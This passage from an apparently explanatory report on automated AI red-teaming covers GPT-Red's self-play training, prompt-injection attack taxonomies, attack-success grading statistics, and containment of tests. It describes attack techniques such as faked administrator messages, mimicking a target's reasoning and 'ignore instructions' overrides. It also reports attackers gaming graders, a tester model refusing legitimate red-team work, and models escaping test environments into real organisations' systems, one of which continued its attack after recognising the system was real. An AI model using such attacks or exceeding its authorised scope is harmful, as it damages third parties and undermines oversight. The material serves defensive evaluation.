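4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The software inserts a valid attack and lets the defender continue its work from that point.
6. It calculates separate rewards for the attacker and the defender.
7. It updates both models on the basis of their rewards.

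In indirect prompt injection exercises, GPT-Red earns its reward by achieving the goal with a valid attack. The defender has to ignore the attack and finish the user's original task. Without the second condition, the defender could learn to resist attacks by refusing all work. In jailbreak exercises, the score depends on how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise the score, and the defender tries to lower it.

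The validity checks are necessary because a program rewarded for success will also find ways to succeed that no adversary could use. Some checks are ordinary code and others use a language model. They reject attacks that are too long or don't match the format of the text they replace. In jailbreak exercises, they also reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have, and attacks that only ask for a translation of forbidden material they already contain, because an adversary who has the material gains almost nothing from translating it.

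The attackers still found loopholes. One defender had instructions to avoid special symbols, and an attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The grading code counted the Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker won. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this one. An engineer who received this example in a list of weaknesses would have nothing to fix in the model.

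### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender. The attacker often settled on a narrow group of attacks, a problem called mode collapse. If one trick works on the defender 80% of the time, rewording it gets most of the available reward, while an unfamiliar attack usually gets none, so training does little to encourage exploration.

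An attacker that always uses the same trick does much worse against several defenders than against one. If the trick works on only three of nine defenders, the attacker will fail against the other six. It can do better by first sending each defender a few probes to find its weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including some that were highly resistant to different types of attack.

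The researchers trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the other defenders, which suggests that the attacker had fitted them to particular ones. This is reasonable evidence that the attacks vary between defenders. The evidence that GPT-Red also produces varied attacks within a single exercise is weaker, because it rests on the researchers' reading of examples.

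Letting the defenders keep learning also helped. Attackers trained against a fixed defender mainly learned to beat that defender, and were more prone to mode collapse. In self-play, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist that strategy. Early attacks told the target to ignore its instructions. Later ones imitated the target's own reasoning, so that it treated the attacker's plan as a decision it had already made. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, this kind of attack succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

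### GPT-Red against people and real products

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the Gray Swan contest that Dziemian's team described. GPT-Red had not trained on any of these scenarios. Against GPT-5.1, it found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human contestants.

Part of that gap comes from access to the target. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single untested attack, and it did much better when it could test drafts on the target and revise them. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too. But OpenAI ran its programs in an internal copy of the contest, and GPT-Red may have learned more from each practice run than the contestants did. The results therefore don't show that GPT-Red is six times as good as a skilled person.

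Wallace and colleagues also point out that people may find new scenarios or entire classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't cover. In this comparison, somebody had already chosen the scenarios, the harmful goals and the places to insert an attack. Choosing these is a large part of a red team's work.

A second test used a live product, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent that Andon Labs had built. The agent talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, orders goods and sets prices. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. Its attack included false information that made a message appear to come from a trusted administrator.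 OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and tests of new safeguards were under way when it announced the result.

The vending machine shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a real product. But it is only one product, and few outsiders would have such an accurate copy to practise on.

The third test consisted of ten data-theft tasks against Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 model used the same software, which let them choose the order of the tasks and carry lessons from one to the next. Each made three complete runs. The two models did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 got stuck on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the difference precisely, but the results suggest that a company looking for easy flaws would gain little from a specially trained attacker.

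GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks that span several messages, and jailbreaks. OpenAI has since used GPT-Red's attacks to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection, so the success rates against GPT-5.1 don't apply to the newer model.

### Dreadnode's three-hour test

Most companies can't train a model like GPT-Red, but they can buy software that chooses and runs existing attack methods. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), a paper from the security company Dreadnode, describes an agent that takes instructions in plain language. The user names a target and a goal, and the agent selects the attacks, writes and runs the code, grades the answers and prepares a report. It can use more than 45 attack methods and more than 450 ways of transforming a request, such as translating it or presenting it as part of a role-play.

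Dheekonda and colleagues tested the agent on Llama Scout, a mid-size open model that Meta released in April 2025. They gave the agent 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. It used three search methods and four transformations, and also tried the requests untransformed. In about three hours it carried out 674 attacks comprising 7,727 trials, roughly 11 per attack, without anyone writing code.

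The detailed results support a lower success rate than the reported 85%. The agent's software classed 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. The 85% matches the report's 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks. Since only 421 attacks succeeded fully or partly, at least 152 of those findings must have been refusals. The software rated the same number of findings, 152, as low severity. The better measure of how often the model gave forbidden help is 59.5%, or 62.5% with the partial successes.

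The success rates for the three search methods are 100%, 100% and 96%, so the overall rate of 85% cannot be an average of them. The three rates are probably the share of goals that each method achieved at least once, while the overall rate is the share of attacks that succeeded.

Speed is the more convincing result, although Dheekonda and colleagues say that a full assessment takes days without having timed a person doing the same work. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of the 573 findings, checking them will take about 95 hours, more than thirty times as long as the test. The test also covered only a bare model, which newer models have long since overtaken, so it is weak evidence about the products companies now sell.

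In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda describes two further problems. The first is that the model running the tests sometimes refuses to help because it mistakes a legitimate test for a harmful request. Models with strong safety training decline to prepare attacks on subjects such as self-harm or chemical weapons, so Dreadnode used a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI to write the attacks and judge the results. A test report should count the attacker's refusals separately, because otherwise an untested subject can look like one the product handled safely. Using one model for both jobs is also risky, because it may repeat its misunderstandings as an attacker when it grades the results.

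The second problem is that Dreadnode published harmful outputs word for word, including malicious code and steps for making dangerous chemicals, without first coordinating with Meta. Dheekonda said the work was meant to raise awareness and demonstrate the research. Advance notice would have had a limited effect, because Meta can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, but it would have given Meta a chance to warn users. Dreadnode could also have demonstrated its agent without printing the material in full.

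Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still outperform the agent at long chains of reasoning, deception that depends heavily on context, and new kinds of targets with little history of attacks. No formal comparison with experts has tested this claim, but it is consistent with the caveat about GPT-Red.

### How finds grow with the number of attempts

AutoRedClaw, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, generates new situations as well as new attacks. It tests assistants like OpenClaw, which keep instructions, memories and reusable skills in files and reload them in later sessions. For each test, the program creates an ordinary task, a harmful goal, the necessary files and working imitations of websites, then adds the attack.

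Some of the tests try to make the assistant save a malicious instruction in its own files. Others start with the instruction already there and measure whether the assistant acts on it. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro both to write the tests and to run the first target, the OpenClaw assistant. After 1,500 generated tests, the assistant had saved the malicious instruction in 20.1% of the first type and acted on it in 46.1% of the second. The number of successful attacks rose steadily throughout, and each cost no more than $0.10 to generate.

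If successful attacks grow in proportion to attempts, their number depends largely on how many attempts the tester makes. A company that reports 1,000 successful attacks may have a less secure product than one that reports 100, or it may have run ten times as many tests.

The number of kinds of attack grew differently. Li and colleagues sorted the tests by nine kinds of harm and twelve attack strategies, which gives 108 combinations. Within the first 500 successes, the program had covered more than 95 combinations in tests that began with a malicious instruction in place, and more than 65 in the others. In the first group, later successes could add at most 12 new combinations, so most of them had to repeat combinations the team had already seen.

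Even this variety took deliberate effort. From time to time, the program counts its successes in each combination, and a language model summarises the recurring settings and phrases. The generator then receives instructions to favour neglected combinations and avoid those settings and phrases. A team that uses an ordinary model to write attacks could easily copy this.

Li and colleagues also chose 330 successful tests and ran them on products other than OpenClaw. About 65% of the attacks worked against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and between 22% and 27% worked against Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two products ran different models, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the software around the models.

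### Keeping the tests contained

Li and colleagues ran every test in a separate container, an isolated software environment with its own files. The websites were imitations, and any stolen data went to a destination they controlled. These precautions matter because an automated attacker is a program instructed to break into something. If it can reach the internet from the test environment, it may break into a stranger's system instead.

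Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* on 31 July 2026 that Anthropic had become the second major AI laboratory that month to disclose that its models had reached real organisations' systems during testing. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the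 intrusions.

These tests measured how well a model can hack rather than looking for weaknesses in a product, but automated red-teaming also gives a capable model tools, a target and encouragement to keep trying. Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were pursuing their assigned task in what they mostly took for a simulation. However, one model recognised that a system was real and continued its attack. Another stopped when it reached that conclusion, but a team can't rely on every model to do so.

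A trained attacker is also dangerous in itself, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company, separate from the models it releases. Dreadnode takes a different view of its own agent, with Dheekonda arguing that the underlying attack methods are already public, though he accepts that the agent makes them easier to combine without programming skills.

Isolation costs money because the team has to replace every outside service the product uses with an imitation and check that nothing can get out. It also makes the tests less realistic, since an imitation may behave differently from the original. The vending-machine test offers a compromise, in which a team can practise in a simulation and make only a few attempts on the live product, with its owner's consent and someone ready to undo any damage.

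Supervision is harder to scale. Spending two minutes on each of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would take a person 4,700 hours. Reading a random 1% would take 47 hours, but would have only about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs that mattered. An automatic alarm for whenever a test contacts an unapproved address would take less work and be much more likely to catch them. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope might have prevented the incidents.

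Finally, the team needs rules for stopping. One unapproved connection should end the run that made it. If someone confirms that a test has reached a real system, the whole campaign should stop, and a person on duty must have the authority to stop it. Stopping can disrupt other work. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day its reviewers found the first signs of trouble. According to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training.

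Much of the cost of containment stays the same however many attacks a team runs. Suppose a company needs six weeks of staff time, at $4,000 a week, to build the isolated environment and supervise one campaign. The earlier plan to test everything in thirty features needed 2.04 million runs per model update, which cost $102,000 at five cents each. Containment adds $24,000 to that, an increase of about a quarter. The shortened plan needed only 70,380 runs, at a cost of about $3,500, so containment costs nearly seven times as much as the attacks. The company can reuse the environment for later campaigns, but someone has to check it again whenever the product gains a new connection.

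## Scoring attacks and comparing results

Even the shortened test plan for thirty features produces 70,380 transcripts per model update, far more than anyone will read. To calculate a success rate from them, the company must decide what counts as a success, how many attempts each scenario gets, and who or what judges the results. Each choice can change the rate a great deal, even when the product hasn't changed.

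### Defining success before the test

Success is easiest to define when the attack tries to make the system take an action. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which a user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and then asks an assistant to summarise the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private detail to the attacker's address and fails if it only summarises the email. Google tries each attack on many conversations, so an email that works in only one gets a low score.

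The team needs to decide in advance how to score borderline cases. If the assistant drafts an email containing the contract but asks the user before sending it, the team could reasonably count the attack as a success or a failure. If the team decides after seeing the results, it may choose whichever score suits it.

Harmful text is harder to define. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a model did what the request asked from whether its answer could cause harm. In one example, a model answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, which more or less complies but would fool nobody. Of the 76 red-teaming papers reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

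Evaluators also have to fix the attempt budget beforehand, because it can change which attack looks best. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. One sets the request inside a science-fiction story, and the other keeps rephrasing it. The story succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, and rephrasing succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five responses per request, the story succeeded on 66% and rephrasing on 16%. Rephrasing also went from five starting points to one, which may explain part of its drop.

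### Choosing a grader

The simplest grader for text searches for refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues used one to score an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and measured a success rate of 96.0% across three small models. The rate was 2.7% when they used a language model to grade how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers also read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

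More sophisticated graders also give conflicting results. Wan and colleagues ran eight graders on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. One author's labels gave similar attack success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, whereas OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes it look more dangerous. The moderation tool had flagged many refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. With a grader that scored harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. One person's labels can be wrong, but the graders' results also conflict with one another.

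Automated attackers can exploit loopholes in the grading, as OpenAI's did in training, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate grader for the final result.

People should then check a sample by hand, including flagged and unflagged responses from every kind of attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how badly graders can do on difficult cases. Human reviewers labelled 6,642 responses that one grader had flagged as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437 (22%). This percentage is calculated from the paper's counts, because the percentages printed beside them appear to be swapped. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other graders did little better than chance. The selection left out most plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the same graders would probably do better on a complete test.

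### How a grader's mistakes distort the rate

A grader can be right about 98% of the time and still make the success rate look nearly three times as high as it is. Suppose a company makes 10,000 attacks, of which 100 (1%) succeed. If its grader catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures, it will count 288 successes, 198 of them false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
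| True successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True failures | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The measured rate is 2.88%, and 198 of the 288 flagged cases (69%) are false positives. Failed attacks are so much more common than successful ones that even a small error rate in scoring them produces most of the flags.

If *t* is the true success rate, *c* the share of successes the grader catches and *f* the share of failures it wrongly flags, the measured rate *m* is on average

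*m* = *ct* + *f*(1 − *t*).

Solving for the true rate gives the correction

*t* = (*m* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

Here the corrected rate is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians have used since 1978. The paper estimates *c* and *f* from responses that people have labelled, and calculates a confidence interval that allows for the limited number of labels.

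The invented grader is fairly realistic. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of 48 successes and wrongly flagged 20 of 992 failures, which is also about 2%. But successes were more common than in the invented example, so only 31% of its flags were false. As a product becomes safer, a larger share of the flags will be false even if the grader doesn't change.

The correction becomes imprecise when successes are rare. If people label 500 failures and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10, its error rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 3.6%. The corrected success rate in the example could then be between zero and about 2%. The company would do better to read all 288 flagged cases, which would confirm 90 successes and establish a rate of at least 0.9%. It should still sample the unflagged cases, although a small sample would probably miss the ten successes among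 them.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is also unstable when the grader is weak, because *c* − *f* is then close to zero. A team can reuse its estimates of *c* and *f* for another model only if the grader makes the same mistakes on that model's outputs.

False flags also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader with a 1% false-flag rate would wrongly count 39.5% of goals as reached after 50 failed attempts at each, if its errors are independent. With the 2% rate in the example and 100 failed attempts, the figure would be 87%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes an attack that tried up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags. A person should therefore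 confirm at least one success before the team counts a scenario as broken.

### How success grows with attempts

A company can't predict how many scenarios a persistent attacker will break from the average attack success rate per attempt alone. For example, two products could both have an average of 0.5%. In product A, every scenario has a 0.5% chance of failing on each independent attempt. In product B, 5% of scenarios have a 10% chance of failing on each attempt, and the rest never fail.

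| Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken in A | Scenarios broken in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 5% |

The two products also need different repairs. B's engineers can concentrate on a few scenarios, whereas A is slightly weak in every scenario and probably needs a more general defence. The company needs results for each scenario to tell which situation it is in. For the same reason, Nguyen and colleagues warn against putting an average rate into the formula for repeated attempts.

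Real products can fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every scenario had the same 4.7% chance on each independent attempt, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The actual success rate levels off much earlier, probably because some scenarios are far harder to break than others.

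*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios broken at least once. In several areas, including cyber misuse and indirect prompt injection, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could break most scenarios.

A team can draw the whole curve from a single set of attempts. If it stores *M* attempts at a scenario and *k* of them succeed, the chance that a random selection of *N* includes at least one success is

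1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two successes in 100 stored attempts, an attacker who gets ten attempts has about a 19% chance. Averaging this over all scenarios gives one point on the curve, and repeating it for other values of *N* gives the rest.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which uses this formula, points out that the attempts must be genuinely different. If the product always gives the same answer to the same text, sending that text 100 times amounts to one attempt. The paper's check is to count the distinct responses. The formula also ignores the order of attempts, so it doesn't suit an attacker who learns from each failure. For that attacker, the team should record which attempt first succeeded and repeat the whole search several times.

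Estimating the success rate for more attempts than were made requires further assumptions. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one. This is more realistic than giving every request the same chance. But a beta distribution gives almost every request some chance above zero. This implies that nearly all requests will eventually succeed, which would be wrong for product B.

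### Repeating runs and reporting uncertainty

A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse again. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, and none succeeded on the first attempt. When they sent each request 100 times at a common default setting, their stricter grader found at least one success for half of them. An informal check by hand found successes for about 42%. Llama 2 is an old, small model, so these rates don't apply to current products.

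Researchers can also measure how reliably an attack works once someone has found it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. An attack that works half the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but has only about a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. The stricter measure is more relevant to a criminal who can send each victim only one email.

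Evaluators should also report how much chance could have affected the result. If attacks break 20 of 100 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 13% to 29%, assuming the scenarios are a random sample of those that matter. More attempts at the same scenarios don't remove this uncertainty, because the sample still contains only 100 scenarios.

Suppose a system fails in 20 of 100 scenarios and its next version fails in 14 of the same 100. The team can learn more by comparing the results scenario by scenario than by comparing the totals. If six scenarios became safe and none became unsafe, a change this one-sided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If twelve became safe and six became unsafe, the totals would be the same, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 24% of the time, and the team would have six new failures to investigate.

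### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of a more general quantity, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker reaches a certain kind of goal. They argue that two rates can be compared if the quantities they estimate are meaningful to compare ("conceptual coherence") and each rate measures its quantity accurately ("measurement validity"). A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

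Their main example of such a mismatch is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on Llama 2. The method from Huang's group, which varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words, succeeded on 89% of requests. The rival method, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31%. But the first method used the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second got only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed, so the gap doesn't show which method is better.

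Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the settings mattered. The success rate for single responses stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings. But when they counted a request as broken if any of 49 responses succeeded, more random settings gave much higher success rates. These settings made some requests less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance instead of almost none, and a small chance adds up quickly over 49 attempts.

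Repeating a plain request can rival elaborate jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2, 50 times each with highly random sampling, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study by Chu and colleagues had reached 88%, and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who reports the best of 50 attempts should show that the attack beats asking the plain question 50 times.

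The second condition can fail because of the test questions. Chu and colleagues meant those 160 requests to break AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such questions may only show that the model answers reasonable requests. Differences between subjects are also hard to interpret, because the questions on one may be easier to get answered than those on another.

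A grader can also make two equally safe systems look different. In an invented example from the paper, half the attacks on each system succeed and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but catches 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a grader's errors separately for each system and type of attack.

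Their argument doesn't apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure. If a stranger's email causes a company contract to leak once, the engineers have a flaw to fix, whether or not anyone can calculate a meaningful success rate.

### Reading a published rate

Published attack success rates for a single model can vary widely with the test conditions. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

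VentureBeat reports that attacks on the later Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. These rates would mean that the newer model is less secure when coding only if both models had faced the same scenarios and an equally capable attacker. Choosing strong attacks can raise the rate considerably. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 4.7% of single attempts in the Gray Swan benchmark, which used attacks already known to be strong, but in only 0.5% of all attempts in Gray Swan's public contest.

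Results for Claude Opus 5 look much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. This is encouraging, but a true rate of around 2% could also produce no successes in a sample of that size. A reader should check six things before relying on any such figure.

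| Check | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Unit | Does the rate count attempts, or scenarios broken at least once? How many scenarios were there? |
| Attempts | How many did the attacker get per scenario, and could it learn from failures? Is there a curve? |
| Attacker's knowledge | Could the attacker read hidden instructions, filter scores or the model's reasoning, or practise on a copy? |
| Safeguards | Were the filters and confirmation steps that customers get switched on? |
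| Grader | What counted as success, who or what judged it, and how often was the grader wrong on a sample checked by hand? |
| Version | Which model and product did the team test, and has either changed since? |

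## Estimating what the tests missed

A success rate describes only the attacks that a red team tried. Before a company releases its email assistant, it also needs some idea of what the team missed. It can compare the successful attacks with a list of known techniques to find gaps, or use the pattern of discoveries so far to estimate how many more there will be.

### Technique coverage

Technique coverage is the share of known attack types that succeeded at least once in a test. Suppose two automated attackers each break 60 of 100 scenarios, one with a single trick and the other with fifteen. Their success rates are the same, but engineers who saw only the first attacker's results would defend against one trick and not know about at least fourteen others.

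Coverage depends as much on the tester as on the product. If a technique has no successes, the product may resist it, or nobody may have tried it properly, so the team should also record how often it tried each technique.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of how much a general test can miss. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of a set of tool-use scenarios. When the attacker could use only turn injection, which makes planted text look like a new message in the conversation, the model withstood the attacker in 36% of the same scenarios.

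This is surprising because an attacker free to choose its techniques can in principle use turn injection too, so a perfect one would have broken at least as many scenarios as the restricted attacker. The general attacker presumably spent most of its attempts on other ideas. Damianakis and Psounis state the budget of 150 only for the general attack, so different numbers of attempts could also explain part of the gap.

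Testing only some classes of attack can make a product look more robust than it is. Let *R* be the share of scenarios in which a product withstands the best attacker limited to one class of attack. The lowest *R* among the classes a team tested is always at least as high as the lowest *R* among all classes. For example, an assistant might withstand emotional appeals in 80% of scenarios, disguised text in 60% and fake messages in 36%. A team that tests only the first two will report 60% as its worst result. The best attacker who can use all three will succeed in at least 64% of scenarios, and probably more, because different techniques may break different scenarios.

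### The list behind AutoPI

To calculate coverage, a team needs a list of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis's automated attacker, AutoPI, uses PIAtlas, their own taxonomy of prompt injections from *SoK* (2026). PIAtlas sorts attacks by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of where the attacker puts it or what the attack is meant to achieve. Its six classes correspond to six decisions that, in a simplified picture, a model makes when it reads something.

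| What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which instruction takes priority | An order to drop the user's task | 7 | 26 |
| Where the text seems to come from | A planted error message that looks like the system's own | 5 | 14 |
| How readable the text is | An instruction in another language or in code | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply | A claim of authority or urgency | 7 | 32 |
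| The situation | A piece of fiction or a game | 4 | 13 |
| The form of the answer | A request to refuse first and then comply | 3 | 18 |

That makes 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The published taxonomy has 131, and AutoPI adds one for a technique that had none.

AutoPI attacks each scenario in up to three stages. It can begin with a fixed, prewritten attack. It then uses a language model to write one short attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques. Finally, it uses a second prompt to the same model to diagnose why each failed attack didn't work, for instance because the target treated it as ordinary data, and the attacker uses the diagnosis to write a different version within the same sub-technique. With three new versions of each failure, the maximum is 1 + 132 + 396 = 529 attempts per scenario, though AutoPI normally stops at the first success.

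In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, Alice. An attacker who can add a line to the article's web page wants the assistant to send Alice a phishing link. AutoPI succeeded on its seventh attempt, with a line that imitated an error message.

### What the sweep found

Damianakis and Psounis tested AutoPI against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on the AgentDojo benchmark. In AgentDojo, an assistant handles banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. They compared a full sweep with a simpler strategy that only rewrites AgentDojo's standard attack, and with two competing methods that prepare before they attack. PIMiner collects a library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning.

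| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques with a success (of 34) | Sub-techniques with a success (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one attack | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |

The success rates are for attackers given roughly the same amount of computing, including any training. The rivals' coverage figures come from longer runs, which gave them more chances to find new techniques.

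Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep, using two thirds as many techniques. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. This resembles the mode collapse OpenAI saw when training GPT-Red, although an attacker maximizes its success rate by always using its best technique.

An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique, so Damianakis and Psounis repeated the comparison with 98 successes from each attacker. AutoPI's sweep then covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI still leads, but its advantage over PIMiner is much smaller than in the original comparison, where it led 31 to 22.

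The most worrying result for the model's developers is that, across all the attackers, every one of the 34 techniques worked at least once. AutoPI's sweep never succeeded with three of them, but at least one rival succeeded with each of those three. The two rivals and a third, AutoDojo, succeeded with 28 techniques between them, so a company that had run only these three attackers would have missed six.

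The results against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant model, include too few successes to support the percentages that Damianakis and Psounis give. They report that AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals' and that it covered 25% to 400% more classes. AutoPI broke six of 97 scenarios, while Climbing the Hill and PIMiner broke five each. AutoDojo broke four of the 57 scenarios it could run. The 400% figure comes from AutoPI's six successes covering five classes while AutoDojo's four covered one. One more success for a rival could have changed these percentages a lot.

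AutoPI also has an advantage in the coverage comparison because it writes its attacks from the same taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use to count them. To reduce this advantage, they had another model label every successful attack without being told which method produced it. They also measured how different the texts were without using the taxonomy. By that measure, AutoPI's attacks were the most varied in scenarios that the standard attack couldn't break, but PIMiner's were at least as varied as AutoPI's across all scenarios.

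### Why full coverage would still leave gaps

Thirty-one of 34 techniques is 91% of the list, not 91% of possible attacks. *SoK* calls the space of attacks "unbounded but not structureless", and the list will grow as people describe new techniques. AutoPI also leaves out some methods that a real attacker could use, such as altered images or strings of characters computed from a model's internal workings.

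A technique counts as covered once it has worked in a single scenario. In the plan for thirty features, which has 600 paths, a team could in principle report full coverage after 34 successes on the same path, without a successful attack on any of the other 599.

Real attackers also combine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis found that a typical handwritten attack uses three techniques from two classes, whereas AutoPI targets one sub-technique at a time. A model might resist a false claim of authority and a fake error message separately but fail when an attacker uses both.

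Even with these gaps, a list makes some omissions obvious. The benchmarks researchers usually use to test agent defences cover only two to four of the six classes. Attackers facing a live defence disguised text and faked its source far more often than researchers did in the collections they prepared. A company can check its own collection against the list in an afternoon and may find no attacks in one of the classes.

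### More successes, fewer weaknesses

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts discoveries in more detail. Its automated attacker, developed mainly at Google, chooses the harm and the user's request as well as the text of the attack. The attacker maps how outside material can affect the assistant's actions and updates the map after each test. The paper counts each combination of harm, method and location as one vulnerability if at least one test of it succeeds. If a note in a transaction could persuade an assistant to send money, and an email could too, that would count as two vulnerabilities.

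ASPIRE uses two language-model "experts" to choose its tests. One explores unconfirmed harms and routes, while the other follows up the most promising results. He et al. ran each expert alone and then both together against Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Search | Successful tests | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
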